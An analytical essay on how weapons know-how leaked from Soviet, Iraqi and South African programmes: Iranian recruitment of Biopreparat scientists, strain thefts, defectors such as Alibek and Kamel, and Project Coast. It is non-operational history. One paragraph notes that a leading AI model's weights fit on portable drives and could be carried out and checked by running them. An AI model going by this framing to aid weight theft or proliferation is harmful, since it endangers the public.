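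Many of the contacts involved Mehdi Rezayat, an English-speaking pharmacologist. A Russian scientist gave the reporters one of Rezayat's business cards, which described him as a scientific adviser in the office of Iran's president. In the summer of 1997, Rezayat joined a visit to the Shemyakin and Ovchinnikov Institute, a biochemistry centre. Valery Lipkin, the institute's deputy head, said the six visitors seemed to defer to a cleric whose card listed him as general secretary of a scientific cooperation office. They kept asking about human genetic engineering.

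Yuri Spiridonov, a crop scientist, received a delegation of five at Golitsino. He said only about half were scientists, and the rest sat in silence. They asked about substances connected with biological warfare. He turned down their invitations because he didn't trust their purpose and didn't want to endanger his contacts with Western scientists and companies, but three of his colleagues visited Tehran. Lipkin also refused, after a friend at the science ministry warned him that an Iranian visa in his passport would not help him work with Americans.

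Miller and Broad's sources said that at least five colleagues had taken jobs in Iran. The article describes five people who could be the ones they meant:

- A senior biologist from a Moscow institute had accepted a teaching post more than seven years earlier, according to a colleague. If so, he left before the Soviet Union dissolved.
- A molecular biologist had gone for two months of teaching. His institute said that he was on holiday and not in Iran, but his mother told the reporters that he was there.
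- Three scientists from an institute in Moldova had been in Tehran for about six months when a former colleague met them there. They said their old institute had no heat, electricity or money for salaries.

The visits are well established, because Russian scientists described them under their own names. The Iranians' aims are less certain. Two scientists, whom the article does not name, said that Iranians had asked them outright to help make biological weapons. American officials, also unnamed, said that Iran might already have turned some germs and toxins into weapons, but admitted that they had little information on its progress. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied that Iran had hired Russians for germ warfare. Rezayat said that accusations like these were common and false.

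Later authors have repeated the claim about the five scientists so often that it seems better documented than it is. Tucker, Shalkovskyi and others all took the number from this one article. Shalkovskyi adds that the five were among the best people in the Russian programme and cites Miller and Broad, who did not write that. The phrase matches a quotation in Tucker and Vogel's *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How* (2000), taken from an earlier London *Times* report that Russian experts had saved Iran years of experiments. Nobody has published evidence that they saved Iran that time. The CIA more cautiously called outside help important to Iran, but American officials told Miller and Broad that the value of Russian help was less clear in biology than in missiles and nuclear technology.

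### How officials describe Iran's programme now

American assessments of Iran have become less confident and then more confident again. NTI's *Iran Biological Overview*, from an American non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, traces the earlier changes. In 1996 the CIA believed Iran held some biological agents and weapons, and in 2005 the State Department said flatly that Iran had an offensive programme. By 2011 the Director of National Intelligence said only that Iran had done offensive research in the past and could probably produce some agents if it chose to. In 2015 the State Department could not tell whether Iran's work on technology with both civilian and military uses broke the treaty.

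In March 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence's office judged that Iran "very likely" aimed to continue research on chemical and biological agents for offensive purposes. Cassidy Nelson quotes this judgement in *The Threat No One is Talking About in Iran* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. She also mentions reports from December 2025 that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were trying to fit chemical and biological payloads to long-range missiles. The March judgement covers research and intentions, not whether Iran has an arsenal. Nelson writes that Iran recruited Biopreparat scientists to improve its arsenal, but she gives no source, and the evidence from the 1990s supports only the recruiting.

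Writing during the American and Israeli military campaign against Iran, she worried most that Iran itself could become the source of a leak. Scientists might flee for fear of prosecution, and armed factions might steal microbes to use as weapons or bargaining chips. She thought such accidents and thefts were more likely than a deliberate government attack.

### Why one scientist transfers little

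People who study weapons programmes as workplaces think that a Biopreparat veteran who had accepted the $5,000 a month could not have brought as much with him as the recruiters hoped, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed veterans of the Soviet and American programmes for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that documents leave out the knowledge that nobody was able to write down. Laboratories adapt standard procedures to their own needs and rarely record the changes, so a procedure usually reaches a new laboratory with a researcher who can demonstrate it. In a set of reviews of the book (*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, 2016), Eden, Egert and colleagues connect this to research on businesses, in which an organisation's knowledge lies in the links between its people, tasks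 and tools. A scientist who moves alone brings his own skill but leaves behind the colleagues who handled the steps before and after his, and the equipment he knew how to use. His skill must also fit the way the new laboratory works.

Kathleen Vogel, who studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also argues in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon, because it takes skills that the people who did the work built up through experience. If she is right, the loss of one person is less dangerous, but a group that emigrated together would be much more dangerous than the same number of people who went separately to different countries.

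Secrecy makes it harder to pass on knowledge, because managers have to limit who may talk to whom. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* found that the small programmes of South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had the same problems as the large ones. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning and secrecy led staff to concentrate on following procedures correctly, and sometimes to fake results. The programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, so a state can overcome a great deal of inefficiency if it spends enough and employs enough people.

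### When one expert might be enough

Schweitzer gives the best reason to worry about individual recruits. In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly estimated that only about 100 chemical and biological specialists were a serious concern, because so few could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer thinks this estimate was far too low, because most countries that want such weapons already have people to lead the work and are looking for specialists to fill particular gaps. They want engineers and technicians most of all, since their own scientists may have studied at good universities but have never built a weapon.

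This fits the research on tacit knowledge better than it seems to. A specialist who joins a working team doesn't have to bring a whole organisation with him, so his value depends mainly on who hires him. Aum Shinrikyo could have done little with a narrow expert, but Iran could have done much more, because it had one of the most advanced biotechnology industries in the developing world and two institutes that had made vaccines since the 1920s. Schweitzer's argument also makes the directors' policy of keeping senior scientists less reassuring, because recruiters may have most wanted the technicians the directors laid off, and nobody was watching where those technicians went.

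It's not very reassuring that two of the five reported recruits went to Iran to teach, because people usually acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it. Lipkin offered to train Iranian students in Russia, but his visitors never accepted and instead asked his younger researchers to come to Tehran for a year or more to teach genetic engineering and other advanced techniques. This would be an equally sensible way to build up a civilian industry or to learn skills for weapons.

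States can also rebuild know-how that they have lost. Stalin's secret police arrested many Soviet microbiologists in the 1930s and put some to work in prison research groups. The main weapons institute moved from near Moscow to an island in a lake to protect the capital from infection, then to Saratov and finally to Kirov to escape the German army. Zilinskas presumes that enough scientists survived to keep the programme going. The state kept them in groups and moved the institute as a whole, which gave them advantages that a lone emigrant would lack. The history is therefore good evidence that a determined government can recover lost know-how, but it only weakly supports the idea that one expert is enough to rebuild a programme.

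New technology might make skill less important. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, calls this the standard narrative and says he has presented it countless times, with the caveat that tacit knowledge still matters. A commentary in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs counters that people have made the same prediction about each new tool since the 1980s, most recently AI, and that the hard part has been building skill and combining many kinds of work. Eden is less sure about CRISPR, a gene-editing method that appeared as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book. She asks which steps still need experienced people with the new tool, and how often the tool makes mistakes. The failure of past predictions doesn't answer these questions, because a tool may make one step easy and leave the others as hard as before.

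### Strains, equipment and contracts

Thieves can also take the microbes themselves, and a tiny sample is enough. Vector alone kept more than 15,000 virus strains, including smallpox and Ebola. Tucker and Vogel write that the gates and guards at such institutes were mainly meant to stop outsiders, although staff were more likely to steal samples. In 1992, during Georgia's civil war, armed men reportedly seized samples of plague and cholera from an institute in Sukhumi. In 1995, thieves reportedly stole plague, cholera and anthrax cultures from an institute in Kazakhstan, intending to attack the Russian city of Khabarovsk. No such attack is known to have followed.

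The most serious allegation is that smugglers took smallpox from Russia to Iraq and North Korea. Tucker and Vogel attribute it to American intelligence sources. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007) reports that Alibek said several Soviet specialists had gone to those two countries. Neither claim has public proof.

Theft began before the collapse. Domaradskij wrote in his memoir that in 1984, when security was at its tightest, a scientist named Anisimov moved from a military laboratory to Biopreparat and secretly took a sample of a modified bacterium because he wanted to finish his doctorate. Anisimov denied it, but tests found a biochemical marker unique to the military strain, and senior officials reportedly covered up the affair. The sample stayed within the Soviet programme, but if Domaradskij's account is true, an employee could steal a weapons strain even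 when the state was strong and paid its scientists well.

Russia also agreed to sell equipment. In 1997 United Nations inspectors found an Iraqi document about a July 1995 deal to buy a 5,000-litre fermenter from Russia. Iraq said it would use the vessel to make animal feed, but before the 1991 Gulf War it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in a similar feed plant. Nobody knows whether Russia delivered the fermenter. Since an official Russian delegation negotiated the sale, it may have been government policy rather than a leak.

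Similar doubts apply to work for foreign customers inside Russia. Miller and Broad's sources said that some scientists did contract research for Tehran without leaving home, and Tucker suspected that others were helping foreign weapons projects by email and fax. More than 100 leading biologists from former weapons institutes attended a biotechnology fair that the Russian government sponsored in Tehran in May 1997. The government also allowed Vector to sell hepatitis tests to Iran, but Vector said it had refused to supply dangerous strains. Schweitzer thought that scientists were most likely to pass on secrets during short trips abroad approved by the Russian authorities. Emigration counts would not include these trips, since the scientists returned within weeks.

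## What do defectors from closed weapons programmes bring out?

The best-known defectors from secret weapons programmes went to governments and inspectors who wanted to expose those programmes, so they did more to reveal weapons than to spread them. Much of what outsiders know about Soviet biological weapons comes from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek. Hussein Kamel left Iraq in 1995, and the Iraqi government then admitted how much it had been hiding. Most of what these three men brought out was knowledge in their heads.

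### Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989

Pasechnik ran the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, part of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. According to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, the defence ministry recruited him in 1974 by offering him his own laboratory, an unlimited budget and the pick of 400 scientists. He said he understood the laboratory's real purpose only once it was running, and that he repeatedly tried to turn some of its research to civilian uses.

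In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) reports that British intelligence checked his identity, flew him to England within hours and questioned him for several years in a safe house. He told them that Biopreparat was a front for a network of weapons laboratories, and that his own institute had worked on spreading germs from cruise missiles. British officials knew little about him and were cautious at first. A joint British and American team visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that the two governments became certain enough to challenge Russia openly only because of a second defector.

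The second defector, Ken Alibek, had been Pasechnik's superior. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he recalls that colleagues in Moscow took comfort from how much Pasechnik didn't know. Pasechnik had never worked on weapons production, so much of what he could say about it would be hearsay. But he knew what Biopreparat was for, which was the most important secret.

Officials decided to destroy everything connected with secret work at the defector's institute and make it civilian in fact as well as in name. Alibek thought this left a major hole in the programme. The defection also led some Soviet leaders to learn about the programme. According to Alibek, only four Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, knew about it in full. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was not one of them, and the head of Biopreparat heard that Shevardnadze was furious to learn of it from an American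 and British protest.

### Ken Alibek, 1992

Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was a physician and army colonel who served as Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. He resigned before flying out of Moscow with his wife and three children in the autumn of 1992. Boris Yeltsin had already admitted that the programme existed, so Alibek's new information was about its size and inner workings.

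Alibek also knew how the Soviet government had planned to deceive foreign inspectors, because he had run the preparations. A task force spent the equivalent of $400,000 on a cover story. It drew up blueprints for a fictional biodefence plant, and officials hired dozens of civilians as engineers for buildings nobody meant to put up. Staff memorised answers to every question an inspector might ask. One of Alibek's experts warned him that only the most gullible visitor would believe any of it.

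For his first year in the United States, Alibek spent nearly every weekday morning in a Virginia office answering questions from intelligence agencies and government departments. They wanted to know which stockpiles Russia had destroyed and which laboratories it had closed. He was frustrated that few of them asked what the weapons could do. That changed after about two months, when he met Bill Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the US Army before President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Alibek writes that Patrick buried his head in his hands when he heard the details.

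Alibek passed weapons knowledge from one state to another, so this was a leak in the strict sense. But the United States had given up its own programme 23 years earlier, and there is no public evidence that it used his information for anything except defence.

### Hussein Kamel, 1995

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, had run the corporation that made Iraq's banned weapons. He fled to Jordan with several relatives on 8 August 1995. At the time, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, was trying to find and destroy those weapons under the terms that followed the 1991 Gulf War. Five weeks earlier, Iraq had admitted for the first time that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but it still denied having put them into weapons.

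On 22 August UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, interviewed Kamel in Amman with an official from the International Atomic Energy Agency. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records Kamel saying that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and all its missiles. He said it had kept two missile launchers and designs on paper, microfiche and computer disks, and had asked staff to take documents home. He regarded keeping the launchers as a first step towards resuming production.

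Kamel's departure had more effect than anything he said. Iraq told UNSCOM that its earlier declarations had been "deliberately misleading" and released many documents. It then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin in December 1990, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war. Presumably Iraq's leaders expected Kamel to reveal this anyway and wanted to seem cooperative.

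It is unclear whether he brought any papers with him. FAIR, an American group that criticises the news media, wrote that he left with crates of secret documents. The interview note doesn't mention him handing any over. It refers instead to documents found at his farm, which he denied hiding there.

### Why the known cases look alike

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who exposed a secret Russian chemical weapons programme, fits the same pattern. Russian authorities dropped their case against him in 1994 under international pressure, and he has lived in the United States since 1996, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*. None of the four men is known to have helped a new country build weapons.

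A scientist who has turned against his government needs protection, and its rivals are the most willing to provide it. They can also use what he remembers straight away, whereas a state that wants to build a weapon needs him to do years of work.

However, defections to a rival are also far more likely to become public than moves to a state that is building weapons. The rival may use the information in a diplomatic protest, and the defector may write a book. When a scientist goes to work for a state that is building weapons, both sides want to keep it secret. Suppose forty people made each kind of move, and the public heard of half the defections to rivals but only one in twenty of the others. The public would know of twenty people who exposed weapons and two who spread them, and would conclude that the danger of spread was small.

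Even defections to rivals can stay secret for years. The Spectator (1993) claimed in January of that year to be the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he arrived, though Zilinskas dates his public identification to 1994. The public cases also come from only part of the Soviet programme. Pasechnik and Alibek both worked for Biopreparat, which looked civilian enough for its directors to accept invitations from abroad. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the defence ministry, which ran the larger and more important part of the programme, had yet spoken truthfully about it.

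The emigration evidence is less affected by publicity, and it also suggests that most scientists who left Russia went to the West or Israel. So the pattern among defectors is probably real, but the known cases make it look stronger than it is.

### How far to believe them

A defector is most reliable about what he saw and did. Pasechnik and Alibek agreed about Biopreparat's purpose, and Yeltsin's admission supported them both. Alibek's disputed claims mostly concern events after he left or things he never saw.

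The best example of a defector mixing knowledge with inference is Alibek's fear that Russian scientists were combining smallpox with Ebola. He had approved early work in this direction, and in the 1990s he took published papers from the Vector institute as signs that it was continuing. Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist who attended some of the debriefings, called the idea of such a weapon "sheer fantasy". Others told Alibek that he couldn't infer a scientist's intentions from the research alone. Alibek acknowledged that he couldn't know whether anyone had made the combination. He knew of a plan from before he left and inferred the rest. His claim that Soviet specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea had the same weakness.

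He also had a financial interest. Before he left Russia, an intermediary told him that the Americans could arrange paid work for him as a biodefence consultant. The Los Angeles Times later linked him to about $28 million in grants and contracts, and found that some of his statements contradicted one another. In the opening pages of his memoir, he says that the Soviet formulations took his scientists years to discover, but then that biological weapons are "cheap, easy to make, and easy to use". The second claim is more useful for selling defences against them. None of this undermines what he said about Biopreparat's laboratories, which he had run.

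Defectors also have an incentive to play down their own guilt. Pasechnik's story of the unwitting laboratory director may be true, but one would expect him to say it anyway. Kamel told Ekeus that he had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing. Fischer, who interviewed him for *Time* that year, thought that he had indirectly admitted responsibility for the brutal repression of Shi'ites and Kurds. Kamel also changed his account of Iraq's biological weapons. He first said that Iraq had destroyed them after inspectors began their visits, but when Smidovich objected that the inspectors had found no traces, he said it had happened before they came. He denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb in 1990, although the Iraqi government had told the inspectors about it.

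Yet Kamel was right about the question that mattered most in 2003, which was whether Iraq still had the weapons. American-led teams found no usable stockpiles after the invasion. Western officials had paid more attention to his evidence of deception. Tim Dowse, a senior British intelligence analyst, told the Iraq Inquiry that Kamel had exposed a campaign of concealment directed from the top, and that this influenced the British approach from then on. According to Democracy Now!, *Newsweek* reported shortly before the war that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone, and that inspectors had kept this quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. The CIA called the report "bogus". Kamel's evidence of concealment made his account of the destruction harder to believe, because a government that had hidden so much might well be hiding the weapons too.

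Other Iraqis told Western governments what those governments expected to hear. An engineer known by the code name Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had put germ-weapons factories on trucks. The Germans passed on his reports but did not let the CIA question him before the war. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003. In 2011 the engineer admitted that he had invented it to help bring Saddam down. The story was hard to disprove because, if inspectors found nothing at one site, the trucks could have been somewhere else.

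Khidir Hamza, who had worked on Iraq's nuclear programme, argued publicly before the 2003 war that Iraq was still close to a bomb. Hussein Kamel had told inspectors in 1995 that Hamza was a "professional liar" who was always looking for promotion. The inspectors had shown Kamel a document linked in some way to Hamza, and both he and the nuclear inspectors considered it a forgery. Kamel's opinion of a former subordinate isn't proof, and the interview note doesn't establish who forged the document. But together they were a reason to check Hamza's claims carefully.

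These problems had occurred before. A book review that the CIA (2026) published describes the "disorder and confusion" that Soviet defectors caused in American and British intelligence between the 1950s and the early 1970s.

### Keeping people in

The Soviet Union controlled who could travel and held managers responsible for mistakes. Alibek had personally approved Pasechnik's trip. When he reported the defection, his chief, Yuri Kalinin, claimed never to have heard about the trip, and a minister warned Alibek that somebody would have to be the scapegoat. Gorbachev spared him, but an experience like that would make a manager think hard before letting anyone else go abroad.

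Security officers also watched the people who remained. A few days after the defection, the KGB's man at Biopreparat told Alibek that a psychic had located Pasechnik in an old building on a large island. Alibek suspected the KGB wanted to see whether he would look surprised. British officers later told him they had been keeping Pasechnik in an old house on the coast.

Families were a stronger restraint. The Americans urged Alibek to defect while he was already abroad and promised to get his wife and children out later, but he refused. He went back to Moscow, told his sons they were going on holiday to Kazakhstan, and put off a KGB captain who wanted to interview him. The family flew to Kazakhstan and back, spent a few hours in their flat so that anyone watching would think the holiday was over, and left for the airport before dawn.

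Secrecy inside a programme limits what people who leave can reveal. Most scientists on the Soviet programme didn't know its overall purpose, because every secret project had a cover story that made it seem peaceful or defensive. Under Russian law, anyone who reveals classified programmes from before 1992 can still go to prison.

States can also threaten defectors after they leave. The KGB could try to lure a defector home for trial, recruit him again in his new job or, in extreme cases, kill him. At a meeting about Pasechnik, one Biopreparat official proposed killing him, but a KGB colonel cut the discussion short. Pasechnik died after a stroke in 2001. His son blames Russian security services for the death, as AFP reported in *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector's family in fear*, but nobody has publicly proved that they were responsible. Returning home can be even more dangerous. Kamel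 was murdered after he went back to Iraq in 1996, and Iran hanged the nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri in 2016, six years after he returned from the United States.

### Twenty million dollars

Governments that want defectors offer them safety and work. Britain gave Pasechnik a job at a public health laboratory, where he spent ten years before founding a company to develop alternatives to antibiotics. The United States has recently tried a more open approach. On 6 November 2026 its military publicised a State Department reward of up to $20 million, with possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information* says the reward covers information on facilities, equipment, scientific personnel and their movements. Iranian recruiters offered Soviet biologists $5,000 a month in the 1990s, and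 $20 million equals about 333 years of that salary.

Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed enrichment sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. A government confident that the programme was obliterated, as President Trump has repeatedly said it was, would have little reason to pay for information about it.

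An Iranian technician could take up the offer without defecting, by reporting where a truck went while staying in his job. Such information goes out of date quickly, but it is easier to check than a claim about what a government intends, because analysts can compare a named place with satellite pictures. Being able to check matters because a large reward will attract people who make things up as well as witnesses. According to ETV Bharat's *US Offers Rs 188 Crore Reward And 'Possible Relocation'* (2026), the State Department did not say what would earn the full amount.

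The reward may also make inspections harder to restore. Iran called it "appalling" and said it could lead the agency's inspectors to spy for Washington. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote to assure Iran that his staff would protect confidential information. If Iran uses the reward as a reason to keep inspectors out, the United States will lose a more reliable source than the tips it pays for.

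### Memory and files

These defectors were so useful to inspectors because they remembered where the laboratories were, who ran them and what the government was hiding. But no one can remember every measurement in a set of engineering drawings, so Iraq needed its microfiche and disks to keep the option of building missiles again. Alibek took about a year to pass on what he knew, and his listeners still had to decide how much to believe. No one could memorise the weights of a leading AI model, but they would fit on a few portable drives. The carrier would not need to understand the model, and the recipient would not need the carrier's help afterwards. The recipient could check that the weights were genuine by running the model, and would still have them if the carrier changed his mind and went home.

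## What became of South Africa's weapons at the end of apartheid?

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons while the white minority still governed, and international inspectors then checked the result. Its chemical and biological programme ended much more messily. The managers bought the laboratories, no independent observer watched the stocks being destroyed, and technical papers turned up years later in trunks at a private house. Most of the winding down of both programmes took place under F. W. de Klerk, state president from 1989 until May 1994, and during the same political crisis, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

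### Six bombs and part of a seventh

The government approved a small nuclear deterrent in 1974. In 1979 it put Armscor, the state arms company, in charge of building the weapons, while the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) went on making the highly enriched uranium (HEU). According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had six finished devices when the government stopped production in November 1989, plus the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh, which some writers include in their count.

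De Klerk's government dismantled the programme before it was required to allow international inspections. The enrichment plant shut on 1 February 1990, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. On 26 February de Klerk ordered Armscor in writing to dismantle the devices, melt down the uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the uranium on 6 September, and the agreement that opened all the country's nuclear material to inspection took effect ten days later.

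The government then declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and foreign observers guessed correctly that it came from bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require South Africa to explain the stock, and the government gave no explanation for more than a year. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered staff to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament that South Africa had built the bombs.

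### How to inspect a bomb that is gone

Since Armscor had already melted the cores, the inspectors counted uranium. An enrichment plant doesn't create U-235. It takes the small share already present in natural uranium and concentrates it in one stream, leaving a depleted stream behind. So the amounts must balance:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

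If South Africa had hidden a batch of HEU, the declared amounts on the right would come out too small. Inspectors found such a discrepancy in 1992. They returned four times and went through thousands of operating records, and the AEC gave them technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. The discrepancy shrank until it fell within the normal uncertainty of old plant records. A large secret stock is therefore unlikely, but that uncertainty could still hide a small one. Similar uncertainty kept American accountants from explaining their own missing tons.

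The weapons themselves were harder to check. The IAEA had one employee with the right background, an American weapons engineer. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) is his account of the work, which took about 30 person-days. The team found that identification numbers on the surviving parts matched Armscor's logbooks, although nobody had kept records of dismantling the first device. Inspectors also watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and reinforced concrete. Kelley found the South Africans highly cooperative, and as far as anyone could tell, everything they declared about the weapons was true. However, they had ruled out in advance any questions about military delivery systems or the foreign suppliers who had helped the programme in spite of sanctions.

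The IAEA confirmed the dismantling on 19 August 1994, according to South African History Online. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. By then it had lost its day-to-day files on the inspections. Kelley writes that some of them turned up in 2008 and somebody shredded them. His first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it.

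### Why de Klerk gave them up

De Klerk told parliament that South Africa no longer needed a deterrent. Namibia was becoming independent, the Soviet bloc was collapsing, and Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, where South Africa had been fighting.

A second explanation is that the bombs were an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. The country was under sanctions and an arms embargo, and the United States had stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor in 1976. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would help restore normal relations, but South Africa could join as a non-nuclear state only if it gave up its bombs. De Klerk's written order described the dismantling as preparation for joining.

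Many people suspected another motive, that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. The timing is consistent with this, because de Klerk legalised the ANC and ordered the dismantling in the same month, and had the documents destroyed about a year before the vote. But the government had stopped production three months before it legalised the ANC. The destruction of the documents isn't strong evidence either, since the IAEA's own team recommended destroying the remaining drawings and parts to keep the design from spreading.

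Two other decisions count against the theory. De Klerk left the HEU in the country, under inspection, although it is the hardest part of a bomb to make. In April 1994 he told the American and British ambassadors that the data from the chemical and biological programme were a national asset, and that he would not destroy them without consulting the next government. If his main aim had been to disarm the ANC, he would hardly have saved that research for it. Fear of a successor may explain why the work was so thorough, but the first two motives are enough to explain the decision.

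### The uranium that stayed

South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium and has used it to make medical isotopes. At 6 to 30 kg per bomb, the stock is enough for at least several weapons. Other governments trusted South Africa with this material but did not trust Libya, from which the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium compound.

In 2007 two teams of armed men attacked Pelindaba, the nuclear site near Pretoria where the uranium is stored. Bunn writes that one team got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors, entered the emergency control centre and shot a worker there after a struggle. Then they left, and the site's security force never engaged them. They took no uranium, and nobody has publicly established what they wanted.

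The IAEA's inspectors could have found out later whether uranium was missing, but they do not guard it. South Africa had given up its bombs in an exemplary way, yet it kept the material for more behind defences that a small group could get through. The transition was not the only reason for the weak security. In 1982, under a government obsessed with security, an insider at the Koeberg nuclear power plant set off explosives on a reactor vessel. The vessel held no fuel yet, and he only wanted to raise the alarm.

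### Project Coast

In 1981 the defence minister approved Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme. Its project officer was Wouter Basson, a young army doctor whom the generals had sent abroad to study other countries' programmes. On his advice, they hid the work in front companies. Delta G Scientific did the chemistry and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories the biology, while a third company, Infladel, channelled money to both.

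*Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), the fullest study, found no evidence of large stockpiles of lethal agents. The programme made tons of tear gas and about a ton each of the street drugs Ecstasy and methaqualone, for reasons nobody has convincingly explained. The worst known harm came from the state that owned the weapons. Roodeplaat made poisons for assassinations, and members of the police and special forces received them. At least once, somebody used a biological agent to try to make a whole community ill.

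A committee of senior officers was supposed to supervise Basson, but the auditor of the front companies testified that Basson alone knew what the project bought, what it cost and how it was used. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) warns that this picture of a lone officer could also be a way to protect his superiors.

The government closed Project Coast in stages. De Klerk forbade the production of lethal chemical agents in March 1990 or March 1991 (Gould and Folb give different years in their article and book). In October 1990 the Defence Council approved more work on drugs meant to incapacitate people. Ministers agreed to sell the laboratories, and in January 1993 a new defence minister, Eugene Louw, ordered the remaining incapacitants destroyed. The programme officially closed in January 1995.

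### Selling the laboratories to their managers

Officials had planned from the start to privatise the front companies, and the managers and workers took them over in August 1991. The state cancelled its research contracts with Delta G, which was worth about R20 million, and paid compensation. Philip Mijburgh, the managing director, ended up with both the company and R15 million. He was a nephew of Magnus Malan, the defence minister who approved the deal. The finance minister, Barend du Plessis, later testified that nobody had told him the two men were related.

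Roodeplaat's shareholders divided about R18 million. *How the taxpayer footed the bill for Project Coast* (Oppermann, 1997) says all ten shareholders became millionaires overnight, but in Gould and Folb's list of payments only four people received more than R1 million. About half of the money went to managing director Wynand Swanepoel through a company and a trust. The Mail & Guardian put the combined gain at more than R50 million in state assets, for investments of as little as R350,000.

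Ministers approved the sale, so it was not strictly a leak. But it made leaks much easier, because the people who held the cultures, reports and skills no longer worked for the state, and the state had no further claim on them.

### What went into the sea

Basson reported in January 1993 that an air force plane had dropped the drugs and chemical agents into the sea off Cape Agulhas. South Africa had just signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans dumping as a way to destroy chemical weapons but was not yet in force.

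The evidence for the flight is poor. The police refused to supervise, so Commandant De Bruyn of military intelligence did. The minister had ordered him to take samples, and Basson told his committee that De Bruyn had taken them at random. But in the official certificate, drawn up two months later, military intelligence explained that it had thought sampling would attract attention. De Bruyn received samples from Basson afterwards, and the police tested those. In 1997 the air force wrote that it had no flight plan or passenger list and that there were allegedly 20 blue drums on board. The certificate lists 18 plastic drums and more than 90 other containers, though the air force may have counted only the blue drums. Basson supplied both the samples and the R21.8 million valuation of what he said he had dumped.

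Some Ecstasy certainly survived. After the supposed destruction, a pharmacist filled a million capsules with a powder that police found to be Ecstasy, and Delta G made its last delivery to Basson in February 1993. The judge at Basson's trial nevertheless accepted that the dumping took place. There is no record that anyone destroyed the biological agents. Roodeplaat's chief microbiologist said he had given its culture collection to a colleague, André Immelman, who he believed would destroy it. Other scientists thought their colleagues might have taken cultures for their own research.

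### Disks and trunks

In the early 1990s the committee decided to copy all the technical data onto optical disks and then destroy the paper. Mijburgh's company got the contract. The surgeon-general, Daniel Knobel, who managed the project, later testified that he had received 13 disks. After American and British diplomats became worried about the disks, officials put them in a safe inside a larger safe. They divided the keys and combinations among the president, Knobel and another officer so that nobody could get to the disks alone. Under the new government, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki took over the president's share.

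These precautions protected only one copy. Knobel had been told to make sure that the paper records were gone, and he checked by asking Basson. Narcotics police arrested Basson in January 1997 on suspicion of selling Ecstasy, and soon afterwards investigators found four trunks of project papers, including technical documents from both laboratories, at the home of his associate Samuel Bosch. Some Roodeplaat scientists told Gould and Folb that they had kept their own reports when managers asked for them back.

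### Basson in Libya

De Klerk's government dismissed Basson in March 1993, then rehired him for a year to finish the remaining work. During the next two years he travelled repeatedly to Libya, where he advised on a railway and on hospitals. He, Mijburgh and a lawyer for the project also set up a company to do business there. The United States and Britain feared that he was passing on weapons knowledge, and their ambassadors raised the concern with de Klerk in April 1994 and with Nelson Mandela's government in January 1995.

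Officials on all sides agreed that the army should employ Basson again, as a cardiologist. The American ambassador, Princeton Lyman, thought this was the only practical way to control him. Western governments were taking a similar approach by giving grants to unemployed Soviet weapons scientists, although few of those scientists had a record like Basson's.

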